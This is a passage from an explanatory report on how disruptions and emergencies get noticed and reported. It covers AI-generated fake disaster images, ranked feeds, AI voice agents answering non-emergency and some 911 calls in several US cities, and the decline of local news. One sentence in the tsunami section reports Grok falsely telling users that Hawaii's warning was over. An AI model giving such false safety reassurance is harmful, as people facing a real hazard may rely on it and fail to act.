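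Ranking usually just makes news less visible, but in this case Meta removed it for a whole country during an emergency, over a dispute unrelated to fires. Local radio and official websites kept working because they didn't depend on Meta.

### Fake waves during a real warning

During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, AI-generated videos of gigantic waves appeared on social media within minutes. Many gained millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond, Beaty (2025) writes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*. Some seemed to be footage from an aeroplane window of walls of water flooding a coastline. At the time, Grok was also giving users on the same network false reassurance that Hawaii's warning was over.

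Some of the fakes were made without AI. *Fake Hawaii 'tsunami' video making waves on Facebook* (Elmas, 2025) showed that one Facebook video of a "tsunami" in Hawaii combined footage of a 2018 storm in Hong Kong with clips from Italy and Massachusetts. A reverse image search can trace recycled footage to its original, but an AI-generated scene may have no original to find, which makes it slower to disprove.

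The videos exaggerated a real danger, so in the short term they may even have encouraged people to leave the coast. The harm is more likely to come later, because someone who saw a video of a city disappearing under water and then heard that little had happened might take the next warning less seriously.

Fakes can also make people doubt genuine pictures. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". For example, an operator that didn't want to admit to a fire at its substation could suggest that a resident's photograph was AI-generated. Neighbours could still go and look, but people in the next town couldn't easily check.

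A ranked feed can also favor false claims because of how it adds up reactions. Li and Gao compared tweets from the 2024 American election that had drawn the same total number of reactions. Replies made up 33% of the reactions to tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% of the reactions to tweets linking to high-credibility ones. In X's formula, enough likes and reposts can compensate for having fewer replies. Li and Gao propose holding a post back until the model predicts enough replies and quotes. In their simulation, this reduced exposure to low-credibility tweets without reducing overall engagement.

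Such a rule would probably spare "No power on my street", which invites replies, but it might hold back a boil-water notice, which people are more likely to repost than discuss. Beaty proposes a "crisis mode" that would put official alerts at the top of feeds and slow the spread of posts containing hazard-related words in the affected area. That should work well once an official alert is out. If a platform switched it on too early or left it on too long, it would also slow posts from the residents who first noticed something new. Beaty accepts that posts save lives, as they have helped responders find stranded people and map damage.

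### The bridge that hadn't collapsed

A fake image can also stop a service that is working. Soon after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England on 3 December 2025, a picture circulated online showing part of Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, in ruins. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains across the bridge. Inspectors found no damage, and the line fully reopened at around 2 a.m., according to Luck's *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption*. The false report disrupted 32 passenger and freight services.

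The image was probably AI-generated, but Network Rail had good reason to take it seriously because an earthquake had just made damage more plausible, it was dark, and a train might have been on its way. Ninety minutes of disruption at night is much less harmful than sending a train onto a broken bridge.

A large number of fake reports could delay the response to true ones. Suppose a railway receives 100 reports of serious damage a year, of which ten are true, and stops trains for 90 minutes after each report. That adds up to 15 hours of stopped trains for every true report. If fakes raise the number of false reports from 90 to 900, the figure rises to about 137 hours. Managers might then start waiting for a second source before they stop trains, even when the first report is true.

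The British government's response to the Lancaster case doesn't suggest that Network Rail has raised its standard of proof in this way. *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), a transport minister's written reply to a parliamentary question, says that Network Rail treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff can slow or stop trains straight away while they check the facts using drivers' reports, cameras, sensors on structures and site inspections. Under this policy, staff can stop a train for an hour because of an image with little proof behind it, but they need other evidence to establish that a bridge is damaged.

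This approach works because Network Rail can check the image against independent sources. A faked photograph can't change what a sensor on the bridge measures or what a driver sees. An electricity company with no sensor beyond its substation has fewer ways to check a photograph of a dark street. It can send a truck or wait for residents to call.

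## What happens to a caller's report when software answers the phone?

In the United States, residents who call may now reach software first, depending on which number they dial. People still answer most calls to 911, the emergency number, often while software transcribes the conversation. But AI voice agents now answer many of the separate non-emergency lines, which take noise complaints, reports of broken traffic lights and questions about city services.

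### Who answers in late 2026

Carey's *Survey* (December 2026) reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey, in which a quarter of the centres with AI used it for live transcription. Only 10% were piloting virtual assistants or automated triage, which sorts calls by urgency.

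Soon after Norfolk, Virginia, launched its voice agent, operators were handling about a third fewer non-emergency calls, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* The city's 911 manager, Steven Summerlin, told the television station WTKR that the agent was handling more than 40% of non-emergency calls. KOAA reports that in Colorado Springs a voice agent answers every non-emergency call first, and that these make up more than half of all the centre's calls.

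The San Diego County sheriff's office put AI on its non-emergency line in March 2026. In the first week, the software kept almost 20% of calls from reaching dispatchers, who also answer 911. On one Tuesday that month, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier, as Figueroa reported in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (2026). Comparing a single day in each year gives weak evidence, because one may have been quieter. But the office later told Police1 that waits had halved and that dispatchers were also answering 911 calls sooner.

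Diverting a fifth of non-emergency calls could plausibly shorten waits by more than a fifth. San Diego County received nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls and more than 300,000 emergency calls in 2025, so the diverted calls would be about 11% of all calls to dispatchers. In a simple textbook model of a queue, with one operator who is busy 90% of the time, 11% fewer calls would cut the average wait by more than half.

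### One report, step by step

Suppose a woman calls a non-emergency line to report that the traffic lights at her corner are dark. A metal cabinet on the pavement behind her is buzzing loudly.

The software first turns her speech into text. Norfolk transcribes 911 calls partly because this helps staff follow callers who whisper or are in pain. Transcription also makes translation easier. Kitsap County in Washington State has a voice agent, Ava, that speaks 35 languages, according to KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026). Norfolk's agent speaks only English. Place names can be a problem, and San Diego's system had to learn that "IB" means Imperial Beach. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, warns that software may also misunderstand strong accents and dialects. In this case, even a perfect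 transcript may leave out the buzzing, which a person might have asked about.

Next, the software classifies the call. In a demonstration in Kitsap County, a caller says, "I think I'm following a drunk driver." Ava labels the call a potential emergency and transfers it to a dispatcher. In Norfolk, software checks 911 calls for terms such as "gunshot" and "not breathing", and can alert other staff when it finds them. Sorting calls this way works best for dangers that someone has anticipated or that resemble past calls. A dark traffic light fits an obvious category, but an emergency number that has stopped working may not. Optus's call centre mistook that problem for a fault in callers' phones.

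The software can then answer the caller, take a message or transfer the call. Norfolk's agent uses only documents that the city has approved, which staff can update within minutes. This protects it from false stories on the web, but the documents can't mention that the traffic lights are dark until someone at the city knows. If the agent gives the woman another department's number, the city learns about the lights only if she makes a second call. For a car break-in, Ava texts the caller a link to an online form, so the police receive a full report only if the victim fills it in.

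Snohomish County, also in Washington, uses Ava. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, a television reporter tested it by reporting a car parked in a fire lane. The call took about three minutes and ended with a promise that a dispatcher would review it. The time to recognition then depends on how soon the dispatcher reviews it. San Diego's software transfers callers to the dispatchers' queue when it can't determine how to help. That is a sensible default, but it gives no protection when the software makes an error it doesn't detect.

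If the centre already knows the lights are out, the software or a dispatcher may attach the woman's call to the existing incident. This saves time when many people report the same thing, but staff may pay less attention to an attached call, even if it contains new information.

Finally, the system stores a recording and a transcript. Norfolk's staff can look up calls that the agent struggled with and add the missing information. Calls that it answered fluently but wrongly are harder to find. Amazon, which supplies the system, sends Norfolk daily reports on how often the agent resolves a question without a transfer. If the agent gives the woman another department's number and she hangs up, her call may count as resolved even though nobody responsible for the lights has heard about the problem.

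### New Orleans: screening calls near a crash

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs New Orleans's 911 line, lets an AI agent answer some calls. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*, the agent takes a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported and that responders have been told about.

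The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue to speak to a person. If the caller says "yes", the agent says the centre knows about the accident. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells everyone else they may hang up. The centre keeps a recording of the call.

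In August 2026 the Shreveport Times wrongly reported that AI would answer New Orleans' 911 calls instead of people. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Karl Fasold, director of the Orleans Parish Communication District, said in WWL's *new orleans 911 using ai to handled some 911 calls* that 911 callers reach a person 90% of the time.

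Fasold also said that each crash brings 20 or more calls. The AI now handles 15 to 18 of every 20, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. If each call took an operator one minute, this would free 15 to 18 minutes of operator time per crash for other callers, one of whom may be reporting something nobody else has noticed.

### When a "duplicate" carries new information

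A call is a true duplicate only if the centre would do nothing differently after hearing it. The first caller may have reported a minor collision, while the tenth can see fuel running towards a drain. Under OPCD's rule, "Yes, and there's fuel everywhere" is more than a plain "yes", so that caller should reach a person. But a caller who just says "yes" has to decide whether the fuel counts as further information without knowing what the first nine callers said. That decision would be easier if the agent told callers what the centre already knew.

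There may also be two crashes within a 200-metre radius, an area of about 12.5 hectares, or 18 football pitches. If the second is around the corner from the first, a caller who sees only the second may honestly answer "yes" when the agent names the street.

On 1 January 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people. Fasold told The Times-Picayune (2026) that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a person, and that the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. Under OPCD's rule, the agent should have taken those calls only if a crash had already been reported nearby and all the operators were busy.

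Twenty seconds is a short time, and a person might also have thought the first callers were describing a hit-and-run. But in a system like this, the classification affects which later calls reach a person. If the centre had kept treating the attack as a crash, witnesses on the same block would have been within 200 metres of a reported crash, and some could truthfully have said "yes" when asked whether they were calling about the accident.

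*Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Department of Commerce's NTIA, describes a broader kind of screening. After a building collapse, a centre could play a recorded safety message to everyone calling from the affected area and keep its operators for callers elsewhere. This would help someone having a heart attack across town. But people near the building, who are the most likely to know that someone is trapped or that gas is leaking, would get the recording.

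### Seattle: what the evidence shows about Corti

People can also miss new information in a repeat call. On 8 April 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in Seattle with knee pain so severe that she could not get out of bed. A dispatcher transferred her to a nurse line run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, and a nurse ordered an ambulance. Hogan called 911 four more times that evening. When she told a dispatcher that she had congestive heart failure, he replied, "We are not going to play that game." The ambulance took more than ten hours to arrive and left without her, according to Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*. Her body lay in the apartment for six weeks before anyone found it.

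The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, says that the department's AI contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Hogan's case can't support that claim because the department began using live prompts from the Danish company Corti in December 2023, 20 months after Hogan's calls.

The lawsuit did not establish why Hogan died either. Judge David Keenan refused to dismiss it because the facts were in dispute, and found that the city owed her a duty of care. Lawyers for the city and AMR pointed to calls made from her phone about two days later. The medical examiner's office did not perform an autopsy and listed the cause as probable heart disease, while her estate's experts argued that lying immobile had probably worsened her heart problems. Her estate settled with AMR in 2026 on confidential terms, before a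 jury heard the case.

Seattle's use of the software is better documented. Beekman reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) that it analyses every 911 medical call and sometimes displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the caller to the nurse line. Dispatchers make the decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The department used the prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. In a Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, but the department later corrected this to 32%. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers' use of the nurse line more consistent, but they did not.

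Whether the extra transfers helped or harmed callers is unknown. Dispatchers may have found more people who didn't need an ambulance, or diverted some who did. In May 2026 the department had no figures on outcomes to share. By September the University of Washington was evaluating the program, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

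A city technology officer warned the department in a 2019 memo that AI could treat callers differently because of their accent, disability or race, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026). The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the officer recommended sharing details with the public, but that little seems to have come of this. The memo is evidence that the department knew of the risk, but it predates the live prompts and can't show whether they are biased.

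The nurse line could also make a wider health problem harder to notice. Since 2022 the city has not tracked how long the line's patients wait for ambulances. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that these lower-level calls "are now out of our system". If contaminated water gave a dozen people mild nausea, dispatchers might transfer all their calls to the nurses in Texas. AMR could spot the cluster by comparing addresses, but the city would learn of it only if AMR reported it.

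### Five callers, one fault

Suppose a digger damages a fibre-optic cable at 7:10 a.m. In the next half hour, people in five towns ring their local non-emergency lines.

| Town | What the caller reports | A reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | A pharmacy's card reader won't connect | Call the card company |
| B | The emergency phone in a lift is dead | Call the building manager |
| C | An elderly man's alarm pendant can't reach the help centre | Call the pendant's supplier |
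| D | The barriers at a railway crossing won't go up | Transfer to the railway |
| E | A mobile phone has no signal | Call the phone company |

Each reply makes sense on its own, but the evidence of a shared fault ends up with five different organisations.

To notice that the calls were related, a person would have to take at least two of them or hear about the others from colleagues. If each town had its own call centre, no one would take two. If one centre with ten operators received all five calls at random, there would be a 70% chance of some operator taking at least two, but only a 9% chance of anyone taking three. An operator who took two would also have to know that card readers and lift phones can depend on the same cable, and have time to ring the phone company about a hunch.

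Software would need access to all five records, so the towns would have to share them, even if they bought their systems from different suppliers. The software would also need accurate times and locations, and preferably the callers' own words, since a category such as "business enquiry" would hide the connection between the calls.

The software would also have to distinguish a shared fault from coincidence. If calls about faulty equipment from the five towns normally averaged two every half hour, an alarm set to go off at five calls in half an hour would go off by chance two or three times a day. With a map of which services used which cable, the software could count only complaints that one damaged cable could explain. If those averaged one every two and a half hours, the same threshold would produce a false alarm about once in 25 years.

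Someone at the phone company would still have to receive the alarm and act on it. The company's equipment would probably detect a damaged cable first, as smart meters can detect a power cut, so linking callers' reports matters most when that monitoring fails.

### Calls that nobody meant to make

Some emergency calls are accidental. A phone can dial if something presses its buttons in a pocket, and devices that detect car crashes can mistake a skier's fall for one. Operators can't ignore these calls, because the owner may be unconscious.

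If a centre receives 60 of these calls a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them takes two hours of an operator's time. NTIA describes automated systems that ring back callers who were cut off before anyone answered and let them confirm that they called by mistake. This could save most of that time, provided that the system treats silence as a possible emergency, since an unconscious driver can't press a button to ask for help.

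Dropped and silent calls can also be a sign of a fault in the telephone network. A centre that lets software close them one by one should still count them by area, so that staff can see a sudden rise.

### The case for letting software answer

Human call-takers could miss reports too, partly because they couldn't answer every call promptly. Non-emergency callers in Snohomish County used to wait 10 to 15 minutes, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, and some in San Diego County waited 20. Max Keenan, whose company Aurelian makes Ava, got the idea from a salon owner who gave up waiting on a non-emergency line and called 911 about a traffic problem. Other callers presumably gave up without reporting their problem. A voice agent can answer every call at once, which is especially useful in a storm. Snohomish County launched Ava on the day of a severe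 storm in 2024.

Operators and voice agents can be compared more fairly by their pass-through rate, the share of attempted reports that reach someone able to act. Suppose 100 people ring about failed street lights, 30 hang up while on hold, and operators pass on 90% of the other reports, so 63 get through. A voice agent that answers all 100 calls could lose 37 of the reports and still do as well. This comparison favours software for familiar problems, but a voice agent may mishandle every report of an unfamiliar one.

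Software can also bring a serious call to more people's attention. CISA (2025), the US cyber and infrastructure security agency, reports that Hamilton County, Tennessee, uses keyword detection to alert supervisors, who can then monitor the call live. A supervisor may notice if the first operator misjudges the report.

Searchable records may be the software's greatest advantage for discovering outages. Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls in Snohomish County alone, and Keenan says it has reached about 15 states and about 40% of Washington's departments. With the centres' permission, Aurelian could in principle search all their records for the same unusual complaint, which no dispatcher can do. But these centres now share a supplier, so one fault in its software could affect many of their non-emergency lines at once.

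### How many emergencies does the software miss?

Officials in Norfolk, San Diego County, New Orleans and Seattle have given reporters figures on their software, mostly about waiting times or workload, but none show how many emergencies it missed. NTIA quotes the 911 director of Monterey County, California, as saying that AI resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls in April 2024 without a call-taker, which the director counted as a 30% gain in efficiency. That figure doesn't show whether the AI resolved the calls correctly.

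OPCD came closer to measuring errors. It audited every call that the AI handled during its trial and found that "100 percent were processed properly", but did not explain what that meant. Even a strict audit of recordings would miss a caller who had seen leaking fuel but only said "yes" and hung up, because the recording would sound like any other duplicate report.

Danish research tested Corti's software on a different task, recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The software was faster than dispatchers but raised more false alarms. In a similar test for non-emergency lines, people could review a random sample of calls closed by software and check whether anyone at the same address later needed an ambulance, the police or the fire service.

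The sample would have to be large, because missed emergencies are probably rare. Summerlin estimates that Norfolk's agent could handle 50,000 to 60,000 calls. If reviewers checked 1,000 of 50,000 calls and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or 150 missed emergencies among the 50,000 calls. They would need to do the same review of calls that people answered to find out whether the software was any worse.

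## Are there fewer reporters and observers on the ground, and does it delay discovery?

When the city doesn't act on a resident's call, the resident can take the problem to a local reporter, if the area still has one. American newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 in 2025, a drop of 75% (Fortune, 2025). Meter readers and some other workers who used to notice faults on their rounds are also rarer now.

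### 238 counties without local news

Northwestern University's Medill journalism school tracks "news deserts", which are American counties with no locally based professional news source. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports 238 of them, about one county in thirteen. That is 26 more than a year earlier, the largest annual rise in at least five years. PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025) gives totals of 150 for 2005 and 213 for 2025, an increase of 63 over two decades.

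The rate of newspaper closures rose only slightly, from 2.6 a week in the previous year's report to about 2.8 a week between July 2025 and August 2026, when 170 papers closed. But the number of news deserts jumped because more of these closures removed a county's last news source. In 2025, another 1,524 counties, almost half the country's total, had only one source left.

Five of the counties with essentially no local journalism form a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois. The nearest regional daily, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work at the paper, said of the outlying counties that "no one's getting there routinely".

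Counties that still have a newspaper also have fewer reporters. Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) estimates that the United States has the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. At those rates, a county of 13,000 people would have had five journalists in 2002 and one now. In the first three months of 2026, 76% of counties had no health article that named a local community, and 77% had no environmental article that did. A search like this could miss weeklies that put little online, so the true shares may be lower.

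New outlets replace only some of the losses. Medill counted 75 startups in the past year, and more than two newspapers closed for each outlet that opened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026). Fortune reported in 2025 that most new digital sites serve cities and suburbs. One exception is Southern Illinois Source, which started in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant and plans to use students and freelancers to cover the region's news deserts.

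Nearly 300 public radio stations reported local news in 2025, and in nine counties a public station was the only source, according to PRSA. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion of funding for public broadcasting. If the stations in those nine counties stopped reporting, the counties would become news deserts. Nine more would equal about a third of the past year's increase. Medill's count of news deserts would not change if a station stayed on the air with half its reporters.

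In Canada, more than 500 local news outlets have also closed since 2008, according to the Local News Research Project at Toronto Metropolitan University.

### How much of the decline did AI cause?

Most of the decline in the number of reporters came before chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google put AI Overviews above its American search results in May 2024. By then newspapers had already lost classified advertising to the website Craigslist, along with much of their other print advertising. Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* shows that the share of Americans who followed local news very closely also fell, from 37% in 2016 to 22% in January 2024, four months before AI Overviews arrived. It was 21% in December 2025.

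The latest newspaper closures also have ordinary causes. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year, partly because American mills closed or stopped making it, and some owners retired without finding a buyer. But AI may be further weakening a business that was already struggling. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that executives at McClatchy, a large newspaper chain, told staff in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business model.

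The best-measured effect of AI is on clicks. If Google's AI summary answers a question, the reader may not visit the site that supplied the answer, and the site then loses advertising income and a possible subscriber. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults, who clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

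Those percentages don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who types a simple question might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Google said the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages, and the rest used its chatbot-style AI Mode. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden. The summaries cut clicks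 by 38%, which *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* later revised to 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the drop. Hiding the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches.

Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment, so across all searches they reduced clicks by roughly 15%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a similar drop of about 15% in traffic to English Wikipedia. The experiment covered desktop computers and all kinds of websites, so the effect on a local newspaper could be larger or smaller.

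Publishers have reported much bigger losses, but over periods in which other things changed too:

| Websites | What fell | By how much | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspapers | All digital traffic | 50% | Four years to 2026 |
| 64 American publishers | Visits from search | 42% | Since AI Overviews launched |
| Small sites (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day) | Visits from search | 60% | 2025 |
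| Large sites (over 100,000 page views a day) | Visits from search | 22% | 2025 |
| 50 biggest American news sites | All visits | 37% | July 2024 to July 2026 |

The first figure is Medill's, from Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). It covers four years, according to the Japanese trade site Media Innovation (2026), and that period began about two years before AI Overviews did. The next three figures come from Tobitt's *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (2026). The last comes from Press Gazette's *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (2026). It exaggerates the decline because it starts from July 2024, when news sites were unusually busy because Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot Donald Trump. Compared with July 2023, the drop is about 22%.

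If the 64 publishers' readers searched the way Agarwal and Sen's volunteers did, AI summaries would explain roughly a third of the 42% loss. They could explain more for publishers that relied on recipes and how-to articles, because a summary can often answer those readers' questions. Google also changed its ranking of websites in August 2024. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that publishers' visits from search were stable until May 2024 and fell after the introduction of AI summaries and the ranking change. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

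Lower traffic has not clearly led to fewer reporters yet. Zhao and Berman found that publishers did not cut advertisements for editorial jobs more than for other jobs after ChatGPT appeared. However, their analysis covers the period before AI Overviews, and their main sample was 30 newspaper publishers with large websites, which may have little in common with a weekly in Iowa. Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, later reported in a court filing against OpenAI and Microsoft that its members' revenue fell by 5% in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *AI content retrieval 'already eating away' at publisher businesses, court told* (2026). The case gave the trade body a reason to stress AI's part in the drop.

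AI summaries may hurt outage news less than other kinds of stories. At 15 leading American news brands, Google sent about twice as many readers to breaking news in early 2026 as in November 2024, while search visits to explainers, reviews and similar articles fell by 40%. Almost all the growth came from Discover, a ranked feed in Google's phone app. A story about a burst water main might still find plenty of readers, but a newspaper that loses income from its other articles could become unable to pay the reporter who would have written it.

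### What happens after a newspaper closes

The most careful evidence on local newspapers as watchdogs concerns companies that break the law. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter studied 33 closures of daily papers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities belonging to listed companies. They compared each facility's federal violations in the three years before and after the closure, then subtracted the change at facilities in places that had not lost a paper.

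Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The average facility had 0.16 violations a year and a typical closure affected 41 facilities, so the increase in violations was small in absolute terms, at about one extra violation for every four or five closures over three years.

A failing local economy could close a newspaper and also push companies to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues tested whether this explained the increase. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one paper, and among large companies and those that local papers had covered most. It also appeared when they looked only at closures that the arrival of Craigslist could explain, and there is no obvious reason Craigslist would make a factory less safe. Together, these tests are fairly convincing evidence that losing the newspaper changed how companies behaved.

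These results don't show that anyone took longer to discover violations. The data include only violations that regulators caught and penalised, and don't record how long each had gone on. If closures had only delayed discovery, the number of known violations would probably have fallen at first. Penalties may have risen faster than violations because problems lasted longer before regulators found them, or because companies committed more serious violations.

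Heese and colleagues also found that factories released more toxic chemicals after a local newspaper closed, but the figures don't measure whether people took longer to discover the pollution.

In a 2020 study, Gao, Lee and Murphy examined how newspaper closures affect the cost of public borrowing. After a closure, local governments paid 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more, or about $650,000 per bond issue, according to BG Independent Media's *The loss of local news isn't just making voters less informed*. At that rate, a town that owed $10 million would pay an extra $5,000 to $11,000 a year. Online media did not make up for the lost papers, according to a summary by Brookings, the research institute where the three presented their work in 2018.

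This measures lenders' fears. Murphy says in Rebuild Local News' *New Report Reveals Local News Shortage is Costing Communities $1.1 Billion* that lenders are "nervous about lending to unmonitored governments". They may expect waste and corruption to stay hidden for longer, or expect more of both.

Murphy and Matthew Baker published an estimate in June 2026 that news deserts add $1.1 billion a year to American borrowing costs. They applied an average premium of 8.6 basis points to estimates of how much news deserts borrow, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*. They did not observe new closures, so the total adds no independent evidence that closures raise costs. The total is also hard to reconcile with figures for Ohio, where BG Independent Media reports that desert counties have $1.3 billion of debt and pay an extra $12 million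 a year. That would be a premium of more than 90 basis points, so the article and the estimate may use different measures of debt.

Having fewer local reporters could plausibly delay the discovery of disease outbreaks, but no one has measured the delay. In 2018 Helen Branswell reported in the health publication STAT that disease trackers who scan online news for early signs of outbreaks were losing sources as local papers closed.

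### Which discoveries depend on a reporter?

Losing a weekly newspaper can hardly delay the discovery of a power cut. Newspapers make up 65% of the local outlets that Medill counts, and most are weeklies. The next issue of a print-only weekly comes out on average three and a half days after any given event, and by then the residents and the utility will have known about a power cut for days.

Reporters matter more when officials dispute a problem or nobody has connected the complaints. In Flint, a newspaper's analysis of blood tests added to the pressure on the state. In most of the other failures whose discovery is well documented, someone other than a reporter raised the alarm: a neighbouring utility in Ohio, an ambulance service in Australia, and hospitals and schools in Milwaukee.

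With fewer local reporters, a slow problem could take months longer to discover. As a rough calculation, suppose residents keep complaining about their water, and each local reporter has a 10% chance every month of investigating it properly. With five reporters working independently, the average wait is about two and a half months. With one reporter it is ten months, and with none the residents have to get the problem investigated some other way. Real reporters share tips and follow one another's stories, so having five would probably help less than in this calculation. A determined paediatrician or university team could also find the problem before reporters do, as they did in Flint.

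A local newspaper may not investigate. Heese and colleagues cite research on pollution by the chemical company DuPont, which found that the local press was reluctant to criticise a major advertiser. But the Rocky Mountain News in Denver, which closed in 2009, broke the story of fraud at the telephone company Qwest a year before a federal enforcement action.

### Minot, January 2002: six stations and no warning

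Radio can warn people much faster than a weekly newspaper if someone interrupts the programme. At about 1:37 a.m. on 18 January 2002, a freight train derailed at the edge of Minot, North Dakota. Five tank cars burst and released a cloud of anhydrous ammonia, a gas that burns the eyes and lungs. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that one man died and more than 300 people were injured, most of them slightly.

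Clear Channel, then the largest radio company in the United States, owned six stations in Minot and relied heavily on automated programming. The stations carried no prompt warning. Police said that they had called KCJB, the station responsible for emergency broadcasts, and that nobody had answered. Opponents of media mergers often cite Minot as an example of what happens when a distant company replaces local staff with machines.

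Clear Channel blamed the local authorities. It said an employee had been at the station that night, and that the police could have interrupted the broadcasts themselves through the Emergency Alert System, which works even if nobody at the station answers the phone. The company said the authorities had not set up their alert equipment properly or learned to use it.

Both accounts could be true. Frightened residents were also calling the station, so the police could have failed to get through even if an employee was there. If so, the automatic alert failed because of a problem at the authorities' end, and the telephone failed as a backup because too few people were there to answer it. The six stations also gave Minot less protection than six independent stations would have, since they shared an owner and its small staff.

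The crew and nearby residents reported the derailment to the authorities within minutes, and people in the cloud could smell the ammonia. The delay was in warning everyone else, including people further away who were still asleep and needed to know whether to stay indoors. A radio warning would have missed some people, because few listen at that hour, and some homes near the tracks had lost power and would have needed a battery radio.

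The automation in Minot was simple scheduling software. Modern software could monitor emergency calls or official websites and read out a warning within seconds. But if stations relied on that software alone, a fault in it could keep the warning off the air at every station that used it, as one unanswered telephone did in Minot.

### Meter readers, line crews and storm spotters

Meter readers who walk past every house in a district once a month sometimes notice a leaning pole, a smell of gas or a damaged meter. Utilities now need far fewer of them because most American electricity meters send in their own readings. This matters little for sudden faults, because a smart meter can report a power cut immediately, while a fault that begins at a random time would wait about two weeks on average for the next monthly visit. But a meter that measures only electricity can't detect a gas leak or a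 pole that is about to fall.

Line crews are harder to count because utilities use employees, contractors, helicopters and drones to inspect their equipment. A drone can photograph more poles in a day than a person can climb, which should reveal slow damage sooner. People in the field can also notice things they weren't sent to look for, as the tree-trimming crew in Ohio did in 2003.

Volunteer storm spotters appear to have become more numerous. The US National Weather Service trains them to report tornadoes, hail and floods that radar can't detect clearly. It once estimated that there were nearly 290,000 spotters, and more recently between 350,000 and 400,000. These figures count people it has trained, some of whom may no longer be active. Spotters report directly to the weather service, so their warnings don't depend on a newspaper or a ranked feed.

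Residents may also be sharing more local news with one another than they used to. In 2025, 72% of Americans at least sometimes got local news from other residents, up from 66% in 2018, according to Pew Research Center. The share who got it from online groups, such as neighbourhood pages on Facebook, rose from 38% to 52%. These groups can quickly spread word of a dry tap, but their members are less likely than reporters to keep calling the water company until it publishes its test results.

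## How do people learn of a disruption when the networks are down?

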